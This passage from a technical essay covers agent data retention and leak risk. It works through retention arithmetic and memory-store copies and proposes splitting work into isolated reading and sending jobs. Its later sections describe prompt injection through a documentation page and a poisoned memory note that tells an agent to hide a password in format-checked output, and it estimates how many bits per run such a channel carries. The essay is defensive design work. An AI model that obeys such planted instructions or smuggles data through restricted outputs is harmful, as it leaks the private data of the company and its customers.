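| Retention | Jobs that can read an item | Chance that the item leaks | Items in one leak |
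|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 300 | 26% | 600 |
| One day | 10 | 1% | 20 |
| None, with a fresh container per job | 1 | 0.1% | 2 |

The expected number of leaks is the same in every row, but shorter retention makes each leak smaller. It might also make leaks rarer, because Al-Tawaha and colleagues found more violations as an agent's memory grew. But if all the jobs that can read an item leak together or not at all, the item's chance of leaking stays at 0.1% whatever the retention period.

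One day would not reliably protect the customers in the example, since Tuesday's job might start 18 hours after Monday's ended. The calculation also assumes that deletion removes every copy. Suppose the agent copies 5% of the items into memory notes that last 30 days, while everything else disappears after one. The average chance of a leak is then

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 26% ≈ 2%

If the notes last a year, 3,650 jobs can read them, and each item copied into them has about a 97% chance of leaking. The average risk doubles to about 6%, mostly because of these few copied items.

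Some products make such copies by design. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a feature of Managed Agents, still in research preview, in which a model reads a memory store and up to 100 past transcripts and writes a new, tidier store. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, the model can find patterns that no single session would show, such as mistakes that several agents keep making. But a customer's name from one transcript could end up in a store that the operator attaches to many later jobs. The operator can tell the model what to focus on and review the new store before using it.

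Deleting the transcripts afterward wouldn't remove the name from the new store. Anthropic's *Session operations* says that deleting a session removes its events and container but not memory stores. The dream also runs in its own session, which Anthropic archives instead of deleting. To remove the name completely, the company would have to check the original sessions, the old store, the new store and the dream's session.

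Products also differ in how short the retention period can be:

- Claude Code accepts a minimum of one day and rejects zero. As Anthropic explains, transcripts from the desktop app and Cowork need a separate setting.
- Claude Tag can delete sessions after 30 days without activity at the earliest, according to the December 2026 version of Anthropic's *data lifecycle*. A message or reaction that reaches Claude counts as activity, deletion can take up to 30 more days, and memory stays.
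- Cursor, a coding tool, offered no way for users to delete cloud agent sessions and no retention setting for organizations as of June 2026. An answer in Cursor's *Retention of cloud agent sessions* says the company stores both the transcripts and snapshots of the virtual machines.

The main drawback of early deletion is that the company may discover a leak after the evidence is gone. Anthropic promotes Managed Agents partly on the basis that operators can reconstruct a whole run from its session log. If the company deletes that log after a day and a customer complains a month later, investigators may have only network records. For Claude Tag, the organization's audit log doesn't record session deletions made by the retention setting.

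A company can avoid much of this drawback by keeping a second copy that agents can't read. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes one such copy for organizations that use its Compliance API, a service for auditors. Anthropic stores transcripts of Claude Code and Cowork sessions from users' machines there for six years by default. A company using this service could delete the transcripts on its own disks after a day and still investigate a leak a year later. The long-lived copy could leak too, so the company has to keep the key to it away from agents.

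### Saving nothing

Some tools can run without saving a transcript. Claude Code has a setting that stops it from saving transcripts and prompt history, and Codex can run an ephemeral session, which saves no session state when it finishes. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, Codex writes its separate history file only if the user has left that feature on. None of these settings removes a sorted customer list that the agent saved in the workspace, so a company that wants no stored history also needs a fresh container.

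The agent can't learn from a session it didn't save. Vaughan (2026) explains in *Codex Built-In Memory Deep Dive* that Codex's memory system doesn't run for ephemeral sessions, so if a user corrects the agent's coding style during one, the correction is lost. The user can still write important rules in a file that every session loads, but someone has to notice which rules are worth keeping.

The company can choose the setting for each job separately. It could save nothing from Monday's customer work, where the agent had little to learn, and keep normal transcripts for work on public software.

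The provider may still keep a copy. Anthropic requires 30 days of retention for its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2, unless it has authorized an exception. Managed Agents keeps transcripts until the operator deletes them, unless the company hosts the containers itself. These copies matter to a company whose rules forbid any retention by outsiders, though they don't count as stored history.

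### Separate jobs for reading and sending

Many tasks need only a small piece of the history. Suppose the company wants Tuesday's agent to list only the library changes that affect its own code. To do that, the agent has to know which of the library's functions the code uses most, and the transcripts of earlier jobs contain this information next to customer data. The company could split the task in two:

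1. A reading job opens the history in a container with no network access, hosted search tools or connectors. It writes the names of three functions to a file.
2. A program outside the container checks the file. It accepts exactly three different names from the library's public list of functions, in alphabetical order, and rejects anything else.
3. A sending job starts in a fresh container with network access and no stored history. It receives only the three names, reads the documentation page and lists the relevant changes.

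In Managed Agents, the operator could run the two jobs as separate sessions. The first would have a read-only memory store, limited networking with no permitted sites, and no web tools. The second would have no memory store. Both jobs would still send text to the model provider, which the company accepted at the start.

If the documentation page contains a malicious instruction, the sending agent can leak only three function names. The company should keep that agent's output out of the history until someone has checked it. Otherwise the instruction could reach a later job that reads the history.

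The check in step 2 also protects against a compromised reading job. A poisoned memory note might contain an instruction to include a password in the job's result. The reading agent could disguise the password in a free-text summary, but the fixed format lets it choose only which three functions to name. A library of 1,000 functions allows about 166 million choices, so each result can carry about 27 bits, close to Lampson's estimate for a bill in a restricted format. The agent would need at least six runs to send a 20-character password, and the company might notice if the three most-used functions kept changing.

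Someone has to design a format and write a check for each kind of task. The sending agent may also do worse work because it can't look anything up. If the agent reads in the documentation that a function has been renamed, for example, it can't check whether the company's code uses the old name.

The split helps less when the sending job needs sensitive data. Suppose the company wants to look up each customer's current address online. The reading job can reduce a full record to a name and last known town, but the sending job must give those to an outside site. If the company's rules forbid that, splitting the job doesn't make it acceptable. If they allow one address service to receive names and towns, the company can permit only that service and run a separate sending job for each customer. A hijacked job could then leak only one customer's name and town.

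The company could also download a public register of addresses, if one exists and is small enough. One job would fetch the whole register, and an offline job would match it against the customer records. No customer's name would have to leave the company's systems, but the agent couldn't use any source that answers only one query at a time.

Debugging is a harder case because the agent may need to alternate between private data and the web. It might read an error in an old log, search for it online, return to the log and search again. Each search would require its own reading job, check and sending job. A program could approve error codes from a published list, but the most useful search is often the text of the error message, which might include a customer's name. A person would have to approve those searches, but one line of text is easier to judge than a shell command that could open any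 file on the disk.
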